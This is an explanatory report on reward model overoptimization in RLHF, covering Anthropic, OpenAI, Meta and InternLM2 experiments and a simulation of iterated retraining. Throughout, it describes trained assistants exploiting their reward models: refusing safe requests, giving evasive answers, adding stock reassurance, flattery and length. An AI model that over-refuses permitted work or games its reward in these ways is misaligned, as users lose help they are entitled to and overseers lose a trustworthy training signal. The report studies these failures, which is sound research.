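Another example comes from comparisons the researchers wrote by hand. A user asks how the US presidential election works. In one response, the assistant admits that it does not know. In the other, it gives a confident, well-written explanation with the wrong number of electors. Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the confident response. The team suspected that the models misjudged this human-written response because they had been trained only on model-written text. Reward models trained on either half of the data would have shared this weakness.

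The separation at 150,000 samples therefore shows only that the policy was measurably exploiting the reward model used for training by then. It could have started exploiting weaknesses shared by both reward models earlier.

### Crowdworkers' ratings of training snapshots

Bai and colleagues acknowledged that human ratings of snapshots saved during training are a more rigorous check. They collected such ratings for their final assistants, whose reward model they had retrained about once a week on fresh comparisons. A crowdworker chatted with two snapshots and chose between their responses at each turn. The team discarded comparisons when the worker was unsure and converted the rest into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

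Elo scores and reward model scores both measure the odds that one response beats another, but on different scales. One point of reward equals about 174 Elo points, so a policy whose reward rises by 2 should gain about 348 Elo points, and crowdworkers should prefer it to the earlier version 88% of the time.

Crowdworkers did rate the policy much more highly as training went on, but the improvement was significantly smaller than the reward predicted. Bai and colleagues present the size of the shortfall in graphs and do not list the Elo values. To find out where it came from, they calculated the Elo scores in four ways:

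| Measurement | Conversations | Basis of the Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from training | Held-out prompts | The reward model's average score |
| Average score in the human test | Crowdworkers' chats | The reward model's average score |
| Reward model's choices | Crowdworkers' chats | Which response the reward model scores higher |
| Crowdworkers' choices | Crowdworkers' chats | Which response people prefer |

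A significant part of the shortfall appeared between the top two rows, which differ only in the conversations used. During training, a policy added a single response to a conversation that other models had written. In the human test, the snapshots being compared had also written all the earlier replies, and the reward model scored the same policy lower in this setting. That part of the shortfall reflects a mismatch between training and testing conditions, so people disagreeing with the reward model does not explain the whole shortfall.

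The middle two rows test whether score differences can be added together. If snapshot A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 points above C, the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C 98% of the time. The real figure could well be lower, even if the predictions for A against B and B against C are both correct. Using the reward model's individual choices instead of average scores avoids this problem, but it barely changed the results.

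The bottom two rows compare the reward model with people on the same pairs of responses, so a gap between them is direct evidence of reward model error. The change of conversations explained much of the shortfall but not all of it, and the adding-up problem explained little, so reward model error probably caused some of the rest.

The ratings show that the reward overstated real progress, but they provide no evidence that the final assistants had been trained past their peak. Crowdworkers also preferred one assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the team cautioned that this might not reflect performance on real-world tasks. The Elo scores measured only helpfulness, so they could not have revealed the overtraining on harmlessness that the team had noticed in earlier policies.

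### Later reward curves

OpenAI partly reproduced the root-KL relation in October 2022. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward looked approximately linear in the square root of KL divergence, with a bend at low KL and occasional outliers among very small reward models and datasets. However, a straight line fitted to part of the data did not predict the rest well, and they left the exact shape of the proxy curve unresolved. Unlike Anthropic, they varied the size of the reward model while keeping the policy the same size.

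They also observed that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a straight line on Anthropic's graph means little more than that reward rises at a steady pace during training.

Academic experiments with smaller models have produced less regular curves. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the KL divergence of a standard run grows too large and then shrinks as training settles, so the run can pass through the same divergence twice with different rewards. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 1 billion parameters on summarization and on Anthropic's dialogue data, using a range of KL penalties. The final reward did not rise consistently with divergence, which they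 attributed to noise in training.

The training algorithm also affects how much reward a policy gains at a given KL divergence. The method in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the policy feedback throughout a response instead of only at the end, and it earned more reward than standard training at almost every KL divergence. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) also reports that its new method earns more reward with less divergence, although it measures that method's divergence partly from the current policy and not only from the starting one. These gains are compatible with Mroueh's bound, because an ordinary training run can fall well short of the maximum. However, a line measured with one algorithm is a poor forecast for another.

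None of these academic papers was designed to test the root-KL relation, and none describes the training of a commercial model. OpenAI's 2022 curves also came from research runs. No closed developer appears to have published a graph of reward against root KL for a production model since then, so it is unknown whether the relation holds in the pipelines that train today's assistants.

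## 2022–2025: Evasive and boilerplate answers from over-weighted harmlessness

When developers reward harmlessness, they risk teaching the policy to refuse or recite safe stock phrases when it should answer, because an assistant that refuses every request is harmless even though it is useless. Anthropic saw this in early versions of its assistant in 2022, and OpenAI later reported a more extreme case. Both companies traced the problem to their reward models. But a cautious assistant is not by itself evidence of overoptimization, because unnecessary refusals can also come from the example answers a model learns to imitate or from rules the developer chose deliberately.

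### Why refusal scores so well

Bai and colleagues noticed that many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed even slight displeasure, the assistant recommended therapy or other professional help. The team concluded that it had over-optimized the policies for harmlessness and under-optimized them for helpfulness.

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, since the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also a harmful one. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Anthropic therefore trained its reward models on a mixture of both. Uneven weighting reduced accuracy less in larger models. When the team gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model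 with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

Harmlessness is also easier to learn. To score well on a provocative prompt, a policy only has to recognize it and reply with something like "I can't answer that." Helpfulness requires a different good answer to every question. The team tracked a 52-billion-parameter policy's scores on both kinds of prompt during training. Its harmlessness scores ended up in the upper tail of the reward model's scores on the reward model's own harmlessness data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range of the helpfulness data. The policy had little left to learn from the reward model about harmlessness, but still had plenty to learn about helpfulness.

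Collecting more harmlessness data would not necessarily have fixed this. If raters consider a refusal the least harmful response, a policy that always refuses cannot improve its harmlessness any further. The researchers wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful, and perhaps to talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation." But crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn when creating the data, so conversations tended to get worse as they went on, and the policies never learned what a sophisticated reply would look like after the first turn. The team had briefly tried asking for the less harmful response instead, but some crowdworkers found it confusing to do this while also trying to provoke bad behaviour.

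The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, but later models still showed traces of it. One model replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on such matters when asked who the most beautiful person is.

The new mix of prompts helped, which supports the team's diagnosis. The harmlessness scores were in the upper tail, but this is weaker evidence because a policy that handled provocative prompts extremely well would also score there. The team did not report how often the exaggerated responses appeared before and after the change. A held-out reward model like the one in the team's split experiment would probably have missed the problem, because both halves of the data came from raters who favoured refusals.

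### Human ratings that fell during training

For a later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), crowdworkers compared snapshots of an assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless using the older human comparisons. This time, Anthropic told them that if two responses were similarly harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged thoughtfully over the more evasive one. The assistant's harmlessness rating declined in the later stages of training.

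The researchers suspected that the assistant was becoming more evasive, and a separate test supports this explanation. They trained a language model to predict how harmful people would consider a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4, and used it to score the assistant's responses to 64 provocative prompts. By this measure the assistant became less harmful as training continued, so greater harmfulness was probably not why crowdworkers marked it down.

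The ratings fell while the policy was still training against its reward model, which is direct evidence of a decline. However, the crowdworkers who supplied the reward model's data had followed different instructions, which the researchers thought had "likely produced a significant amount of data favoring evasiveness." The policy may have been learning what those earlier raters had rewarded, which would make this another case of the rater–developer gap. Anthropic (2023) gave a similar explanation in a short public note, stating that crowdworkers often reward evasive responses to unethical requests.

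An assistant trained only for helpfulness also received lower harmlessness ratings late in training, which the researchers attributed to its growing willingness to help with dangerous tasks. A falling rating can therefore have opposite causes, and developers need to read the responses to identify the cause.

### Stock reassurance and softer labels

The main experiment in *Constitutional AI* replaced human judgements of harmlessness with judgements by a language model. First, a model criticized and rewrote its own responses to provocative prompts according to written principles, and the team fine-tuned another model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of responses. A language model judged each pair by a principle, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The team trained a reward model on 182,831 of these judgements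 and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then trained the policy against it.

The resulting assistants were almost never evasive, but the researchers found that over-training made some of them respond too harshly to harmful prompts. Others added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their responses to provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one correctly rejected the idea, then assured the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were. Citing Gao and colleagues, the developer's own researchers called this "Goodharting behavior" and attributed it to over-training against the reward. Changing the source of the labels had not prevented it.

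One remedy was to rewrite the principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory responses. This changed what the reward model measured, whereas stopping training earlier would only have limited how much the policy could exploit the reward model.

The team also used 16 principles instead of one, picking one at random for each comparison. If the judge responds oddly to the wording of one principle, only about a sixteenth of the labels are affected. Qualities that the judge favours under many principles still affect the labels. The researchers found that varying the principle made the reward model's scores more robust.

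The third remedy was to soften the labels. Suppose the judge gives response A a 60% chance of being the less harmful one. A hard label records only that A won, while a soft label tells the reward model to aim for 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that best fits a target probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives the following values for a single pair:

| Target probability for the better response | Best-fitting score gap |
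|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | No upper limit |

Hard labels push the two scores apart indefinitely, which strongly rewards a policy for exaggerating whatever the judge rates highly. The team got much better results with soft labels and suggested this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its reasoning usually committed it to one answer, so its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1 and no longer worked as soft labels. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more. They used the narrower range for their main results.

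With the narrower range, even a response the judge was certain about should score only about 0.4 points above its rival. Small gaps can still add up over a series of comparisons, so a policy could keep gaining reward, though more slowly, by becoming steadily more reassuring. The researchers assessed most of these improvements by reading the outputs, so it is unclear how much each remedy contributed.

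### A reward model that failed to penalize refusals

The OpenAI paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a first attempt to reward safe behaviour using human comparisons. The resulting policy earned a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the evaluation set.

The team had asked annotators to collect four varied responses to each prompt and rate them from 1 to 7, but did not initially specify how often a safe prompt should come with a badly rated refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had one. Across the whole dataset, good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. Safety comparisons made up 1% of the reward model's training data, but the imbalance was enough to harm the policy.

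The researchers found that on safe prompts, the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. For every safe prompt, they then replaced one response with a refusal from a list of about 50, marked it as a poor response, and retrained. The new policy no longer refused everything.

This is stronger evidence than Anthropic had in 2022, because OpenAI's team found the error in the reward model's scores, changed the data that caused it and saw the behaviour improve. The cause also differed: Anthropic's raters had probably favoured evasion, while OpenAI's had seen too few unnecessary refusals for the reward model to learn that they were bad. OpenAI could therefore fix most of the problem by covering the same raters' preferences better in the data.

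The corrected policy was still too cautious, so Mu and colleagues tried rewarding explicit rules. They broke their safety guidelines into simple statements, such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response is judgmental", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. Because a language model judges the rules, these rewards differ from the program-checked rewards that developers use for mathematics and code. The total reward was

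R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is the probability of a statement or a combination of statements, and each w is its weight. To choose the weights, the team generated four responses per prompt, ranked them by the guidelines, and penalized any weights that failed to put a better response at least one point above a worse one. With these weights, an unnecessary refusal lost reward directly whenever the policy produced one.

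The table shows results for the largest policies, converted into failure rates. OpenAI researchers familiar with the guidelines judged the responses in the first two columns without knowing which model had written them. The last column uses XSTest, a public set of safe prompts that look dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

| Training | Unsafe responses | Safe prompts refused | XSTest prompts refused |
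|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| With corrected human safety data | 0.0% | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| With rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The rules removed most of the unnecessary refusals but allowed a few more unsafe responses than the human data did. They also depended on a capable judge. The smallest judge model tested was right about the statements 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest, and policies trained with smaller judges refused more safe requests. Setting the weights by hand instead of fitting them generally led to more refusals.

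These experiments used a setup resembling OpenAI's production training. The largest policies were comparable in size to GPT-4 but were trained on much less varied data. The paper does not link any of the results to a released version of ChatGPT.

### Refusals learned from examples

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta measured how safety data affected refusals while it was developing a model for release. Its researchers trained six versions of the model, keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and varying the safety data from none to all of about 100,000 examples. As they added safety data, the average score from Meta's safety reward model rose substantially, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same.

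The researchers nevertheless noticed that versions with more safety training answered certain questions more conservatively. They trained a classifier to detect false refusals, in which the model refuses a legitimate request because of irrelevant safety concerns. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of prompts in the ordinary helpfulness test. It did so far more often on 210 prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The false refusal rate on both sets rose with the amount of safety data.

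False refusals on ordinary prompts were too rare to affect an average score much, which helps explain why they didn't show up in the helpfulness reward. But this experiment doesn't show that anyone over-trained the model against a reward. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on each data mixture, so the results show the effect of the data but don't separate it from the effect of a reward.

*Llama 2* also describes a source of refusals unrelated to reward optimization. The team placed an instruction to be safe and responsible before a provocative prompt, recorded the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Doing this with harmless prompts increased false refusals, so the team restricted the method to provocative ones. Even on those, the model sometimes overemphasized the instruction and gave vague answers. The team then used its safety reward model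 as a filter, keeping the answer given with the instruction only if it scored higher than the original.

In one of the published examples, the model refuses to write a silly guide arguing that the moon landing was faked. Meta's annotators had classified the request as disinformation, and the model was instructed to refute any false claims in its answer. In cases like this, a refusal that a user finds excessive may be what the developer asked for.

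For Llama 3, Meta tried to manage false refusals largely through its choice of training examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a set of borderline prompts that helped the model tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Meta used them in both supervised training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety.

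Excessive caution can appear without a separate reward model. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Equilibrate RLHF* that a model trained with DPO only on safety comparisons struggled with ordinary requests, such as explaining the greenhouse effect. Adding more safety data tended to weaken general abilities and did not consistently make the models safer in their experiments at Alibaba, which used open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. DPO still fits a policy to people's preferences, so these results do not rule out over-training on those preferences. But they show that a developer cannot infer a faulty reward model from refusals alone.

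The form of the example answers can matter as much as their number, and a model can evidently learn the habit of refusing from the wording of a few hundred examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on safety examples that either stated a refusal or gave only the reasons for declining. When the examples contained only the refusal, the model complied with 48% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on 256 examples, 24% after 1,024 and 16% after 2,048. When they contained only reasons, compliance with safe prompts stayed between 71% and 75% from 256 to 1,024 examples. Over that range, both kinds of training kept compliance with harmful prompts at 6% or less.

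### Changing the rule as well as the reward

OpenAI's later changes addressed refusals that its own policy required. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company had trained ChatGPT's models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. The researchers considered this appropriate for early models such as the first GPT-4, but too crude for models that could reason about a request. For example, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnic material, but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously.

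With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which judge the response instead of the request. The model may answer in full, give general information without dangerous details, or decline and suggest alternatives. During reinforcement learning, it earns

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6. A reward for refusing correctly could have given both full credit. A helpful but seriously unsafe answer earns nothing because its safety score is zero.

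OpenAI tested the change by training two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the model trained on safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for benign ones. This suggests the new training mostly made justified refusals more useful and did less to eliminate unjustified ones.

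People compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the new model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. GPT-5's reasoning version beat o3 by 56% to 32%, although those two models differed in many other ways. The main comparisons use helpfulness scores, so they don't give an over-refusal rate to compare with OpenAI's 2024 figures.

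Yuan and colleagues blame the old all-or-nothing rule, not excessive training against a reward, so the switch to safe completions is not evidence that o3's developers had overoptimized a reward model. The new reward could also have flaws. For example, it rewards constructive alternatives, so a policy might learn to add a list of them to every refusal whether or not they help.

Anthropic seems to have moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues cite its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a public report on the model's testing and safety), which describes preferring responses that follow policy and are more helpful.

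In 2026, researchers were still designing rewards to prevent unnecessary refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training in which every response to a harmless prompt receives two scores, one from a general reward model for helpfulness and one from GPT-5-mini, which checks whether the response is a refusal. The policy trains on the average of the two, so a refusal lowers the reward even if the helpfulness model doesn't penalize it.

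## 2022–2024: Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

As training changes a policy, its responses become less like those its reward model learned from. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model often ends in overoptimization.

Between 2022 and 2024, several developers responded to overoptimization by collecting comparisons of the updated policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them before training the policy further. Meta reported no sign that its reward model had diverged from human preference, and suggested that this process might be the reason.

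### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

KL divergence roughly indicates how quickly the old data stops being useful. Suppose the starting policy ends one response in 22,000 with a particular flourish, and training changes the policy only so that every response ends that way. The new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is then ln(22,000), or about 10. Anthropic's first helpfulness dataset had 44,000 comparisons, or 88,000 responses, so a dataset of that size from the starting policy would contain the flourish about four times. A reward model can learn little from four examples about whether people like the flourish, so its score would be close to a guess, and training favours whatever the reward model scores too highly.

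To correct this, the developer samples responses from the latest policy, asks raters to compare them, retrains the reward model on both the old and new comparisons, and trains a policy against the new reward model. If raters dislike the flourish, the new model should give it a lower score. The developer can repeat the cycle as often as the budget allows.

The responses in the new comparisons need some variety. If both responses end with the same flourish, the rater's choice between them doesn't show whether the flourish is good. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, but developers can add variety by comparing responses from different versions of the model.

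### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues' reward models were least reliable on high-scoring responses, so the team used its own policies to collect more of them. For about five weeks, crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies, and the team retrained both the reward model and the policy roughly once a week. It called this "iterated online" training, although each round trained a new policy instead of continuing to train the previous one. To keep the responses varied, the team deployed snapshots from several rounds at once.

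Sampling from the updated policies added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 44,000 from the starting model and 52,000 from best-of-n sampling, but no harmlessness comparisons. The final reward model scored the new responses higher on average than the older ones. This is weak evidence that they were better, because the policies that wrote them had trained against earlier versions of the same reward model.

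Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to earlier ones, but the online policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled experiment, training two 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness only, with the same settings. It trained one policy's reward model on the 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses, and the other's on the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 each from the starting model, best-of-n sampling and the online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit did not come simply from more comparisons.

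The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the online policies' responses, because best-of-n sampling supplied another third of the mixture. Bai and colleagues also thought their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better regardless of which model wrote the responses. The experiment compared the quality of the two policies but didn't test whether either had started to decline. Even with weekly retraining, the reward was not fully reliable, since the crowdworkers' ratings of the online policies still rose less than it predicted.

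### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

Meta used a similar cycle on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, the assistant it released in 2023 in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two versions of the model. Meta collected these comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last and totalled about 1.4 million. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy can quickly fall on responses from a newer policy, so Meta gathered comparisons using its latest models before each round of training.

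Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It also kept public preference datasets in the training mix after it had enough data of its own, partly because broader data might make the reward models harder to exploit.

Meta trained five successive versions of the assistant, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4, it used only rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on responses selected by best-of-n sampling. It sampled candidate responses only from the largest model and fine-tuned the smaller models on that model's selected responses. After V4, Meta followed rejection sampling with PPO.

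Rejection sampling puts less optimization pressure on a reward model than PPO does. All the responses in a round come from the same policy, so the reward model's scores cannot change the policy until the round ends. With PPO, each update changes the responses that the reward model scores next, so repeated updates can move the policy much further toward responses that the reward model overrates.

The effects of repeated rejection sampling still accumulate. If the reward model stays fixed and a policy learns to reproduce the best of 10 responses perfectly, the best of 10 from that new policy is equivalent to the best of 100 from the original. After three rounds, it is equivalent to the best of 1,000, and the KL divergence from the original policy has grown from 1.4 after one round to 5.9. Retraining the reward model between rounds slightly changes the selection standard, so a quirk in one reward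 model has less chance to compound.

Meta trained V3 only on samples from V2. Although the models were improving overall, the researchers noticed from reading outputs that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines of poetry. They suspected that the model was forgetting skills, and they fixed the problem by bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions. The episode shows that a general improvement can hide the loss of a particular skill, though it was probably not a case of reward hacking.

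For PPO, Meta subtracted a KL penalty and trained for 200 to 400 updates of 512 responses each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 in total. It used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop early. *Llama 2* describes the penalty as useful for stabilizing training and reducing reward hacking. This may mean that Meta saw reward hacking in some runs with little or no penalty, but the paper reports no measurements from such runs.

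### How Meta looked for divergence

Meta first checked its reward models against direct ratings of quality. Three annotators rated each answer in a test set on a seven-point scale, and higher ratings generally went with higher reward scores. This supports using the score to judge a single response, even though the reward models had learned only from comparisons. But the paper does not separate the ratings by stage of training, so readers can't tell from this check whether the match worsened as optimization continued.

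To watch for that problem, Meta used a second, more general reward model trained on a variety of public preference datasets. Citing Goodhart's law, Meta wrote, "We have not yet observed any such divergence," and hypothesized that "iterative model updates may be helping to prevent this."

The general reward model served as a held-out reward model, but its independence is uncertain because Meta also trained its own reward models on public preference data and did not report how much the datasets overlapped. It is also unclear how well a reward model trained on public data could judge Llama 2-Chat. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, two publicly available reward models matched the annotators' choices only 53% and 54% of the time, compared with 63% for Meta's helpfulness reward model and 50% for guessing. The general reward model may have been more accurate than the two public ones, and an average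 over many responses can reveal a change that single comparisons miss. But Meta did not publish the general model's accuracy or plot its scores against those of the training reward models.

Meta also had people compare the new and previous versions in the next round of annotation. This is a better safeguard because it uses fresh human judgements on new prompts. It could catch a version that was worse than the last one, but not necessarily one that had been better earlier in its own training.

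The size of Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. Meta's reward models rated Llama 2-Chat higher on both helpfulness and safety after V3. Meta warned that these models might favour a policy trained against them, so it also used GPT-4 as a judge. Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. In a separate human evaluation of helpfulness, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. The human evaluation used different prompts and counted ties, so these figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that Meta was right not to rely on its own reward models to measure its lead.

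Meta may have seen no divergence for reasons other than retraining the reward model. It relied on rejection sampling alone until V4, penalized KL divergence during PPO and stopped runs early. Any of these could have prevented overoptimization even with a fixed reward model. Meta did not report a matched run without retraining, so its result is weak evidence about which safeguard mattered.

### The cost of new labels and InternLM2's patches

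Collecting labels on this scale is expensive. Even at one minute each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would take about 23,600 hours. New labels also become less informative as the model improves. Meta's annotators increasingly rated their preferred response as only negligibly better, or said they were unsure. The helpfulness reward model matched their choice on about 55% of such pairs, compared with 81% when they rated one response significantly better. More of the labelling budget in later rounds therefore goes to choices that are hard for both people and reward models.

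*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a way to deal with known exploits with little new data. InternLM2 is a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory with up to 20 billion parameters. Its developers retrained the reward model in two ways. In the "fast path", they added 20 to 100 preference pairs aimed at each exploit they found the policy using. In the "slow path", they used newer comparisons to improve the reward model more generally.

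Meta's last weekly batch was about 2,500 times larger than even a patch of 100 pairs. The method can work with so few examples because someone has already identified the problem and can choose pairs that differ in the relevant way, so it offers little protection against an exploit that nobody has noticed. The fast path is evidence that exploits appeared during the training of a model the laboratory released, though it doesn't show how much they reduced quality.

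The InternLM2 team described its PPO training as remarkably stable and partly credited its online training. Stable here means that training did not break down, not that the reward kept matching human preference. The outside benchmarks in *InternLM2 Technical Report* provide little evidence about that match, because a model could keep its knowledge while its answers became more irritating to read, and a loss of skill could have causes other than the reward model. The 20-billion-parameter model scored 66.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both before and after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of Chinese mathematics problems fell from 43.1 to 38.0, while its score on the English set rose from 40.1 to 42.3.

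### Llama 3 and the move to direct preference optimization

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta again collected comparisons and retrained in rounds, but the reward model had a smaller role. Meta still used it to select the best of several responses for fine-tuning. It then trained on its most recent batches of human comparisons with DPO instead of PPO, which it had used for Llama 2-Chat. Meta also tried PPO for Llama 3, but found that DPO needed less computation and performed better.

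DPO uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores. Each response gets an implied score

s(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the policy at the start of the DPO stage, and β is a constant. Training puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy so that the formula better predicts the raters' choices. For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred response ten times as likely as before and the rejected one ten times less likely. Their implied scores are 0.23 and −0.23, and the formula gives the preferred response a 61% chance of winning.

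DPO trains the policy on pairs of responses that people have already compared. The policy does not generate new responses for a reward model to score during this stage, so it cannot learn to exploit that model's errors. The reward model is used only before DPO, to select from a limited number of samples. This optimizes against the reward model less than PPO would, although the model's errors can still enter the policy through the selected responses.

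Preference data for DPO also goes stale as the model changes, because the raters compared responses from an older policy. This is a good reason to use recent batches. DPO can also overfit to quirks in the comparisons, because it treats even a marginal preference as a hard label. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's DPO stage used fewer training steps than its supervised stage, which limits this overfitting.

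This change also leaves outsiders with less evidence, because a DPO stage produces no reward curve to compare with human ratings. A decline in quality would be visible only in the ratings, in benchmarks or in the responses themselves.

For some skills, Meta skipped rejection sampling, the step in which the reward model selects among responses. It saw no benefit from this step on its benchmarks for tool use, such as running code or searching the web. Annotators chose between two messages, or corrected one if both had major problems. For mathematics, Meta filtered the model's worked solutions by their final answers and trained separate reward models to detect mistakes in the reasoning steps.

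### Does retraining solve the problem?

The best way to answer this question would be to train matched policies with and without retraining the reward model, and have people rate both throughout. None of these developers published such an experiment. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a small simulated version in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy through four rounds of PPO, and their main reward models had 70 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters, labelling responses to 1,000 prompts per round and providing the gold score.

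Retraining the reward model considerably reduced overoptimization. In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once KL divergence passed about 200, and it eventually dropped below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high KL divergence. The gap between the proxy reward and the gold score narrowed with each round, but by less after the third. Every design the researchers tried still showed some overoptimization after the fourth round.

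| Design choice | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Using everything worked best |
| Reward used in training | Latest reward model, or several combined by score or by weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting point for each round | Original policy, previous policy, or a blend | The original policy was the most reliable |

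Using all the comparisons gives the reward model four times as much data by the last round, which could explain the improvement even if fresh responses have no special benefit. But the first two options in the top row kept the amount of data constant, and both still did much better than the first round. This agrees with Anthropic's equal-size experiment and is somewhat stronger evidence, because the same simulated rater supplied every label.

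A better reward model could not always repair a policy that had already overoptimized, so each round's starting point mattered. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Long training had also made its responses less varied, which gave later rounds a narrower range of responses to learn from. Blending the previous policy with its own starting point allowed steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

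Anthropic and Meta had avoided this problem. Anthropic returned to its original model in each round, and Meta started each new version of Llama 2-Chat from the base model while drawing training samples from recent versions. Both also kept their older comparisons. Their pipelines therefore resembled the most reliable design in the simulation, which makes it more plausible that retraining contributed to Meta's clean result. However, restarting limits how far the policy can build on earlier rounds.

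Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions moved apart at high KL divergence, most quickly in the first round. A retrained reward model is more accurate on responses similar to those it was trained on, but the policy can still learn to produce responses unlike them.

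Theory also does not guarantee that repeated retraining will converge. Ideally, the process would reach a reward model that stays the same when the developer trains a policy against it and then retrains it on that policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady progress towards such a reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model produces only a small change in the responses. PPO generally does not meet this condition, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

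These results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial pipeline. The models were tiny, and each round added far fewer labels than any of Meta's weekly batches. Larger reward models did better in these experiments, especially when the team combined several of them. The simulation also leaves out the gap between what raters prefer and what developers want. Retraining does not close that gap, as OpenAI's 2019 summarizers showed by copying text from the source.

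Later work has tried to remove the delay between rounds. *Cooper* (2025) describes a method that updates the reward model during policy training, using rule-based checks to identify correct answers, and reports that it reduced reward hacking. The method avoids the cost of new human labels, but only for tasks where a program can recognize a correct answer. A 2026 test of retraining on preferences, covered later, failed.

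## 2024–2025: Exploits named in open-weight model reports

Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download, and their developers often publish technical reports on the training. Some reports from 2024 and 2025 name response features that a reward model scored too highly. Length is the most common, but developers also mention flattery and answers that praise themselves.

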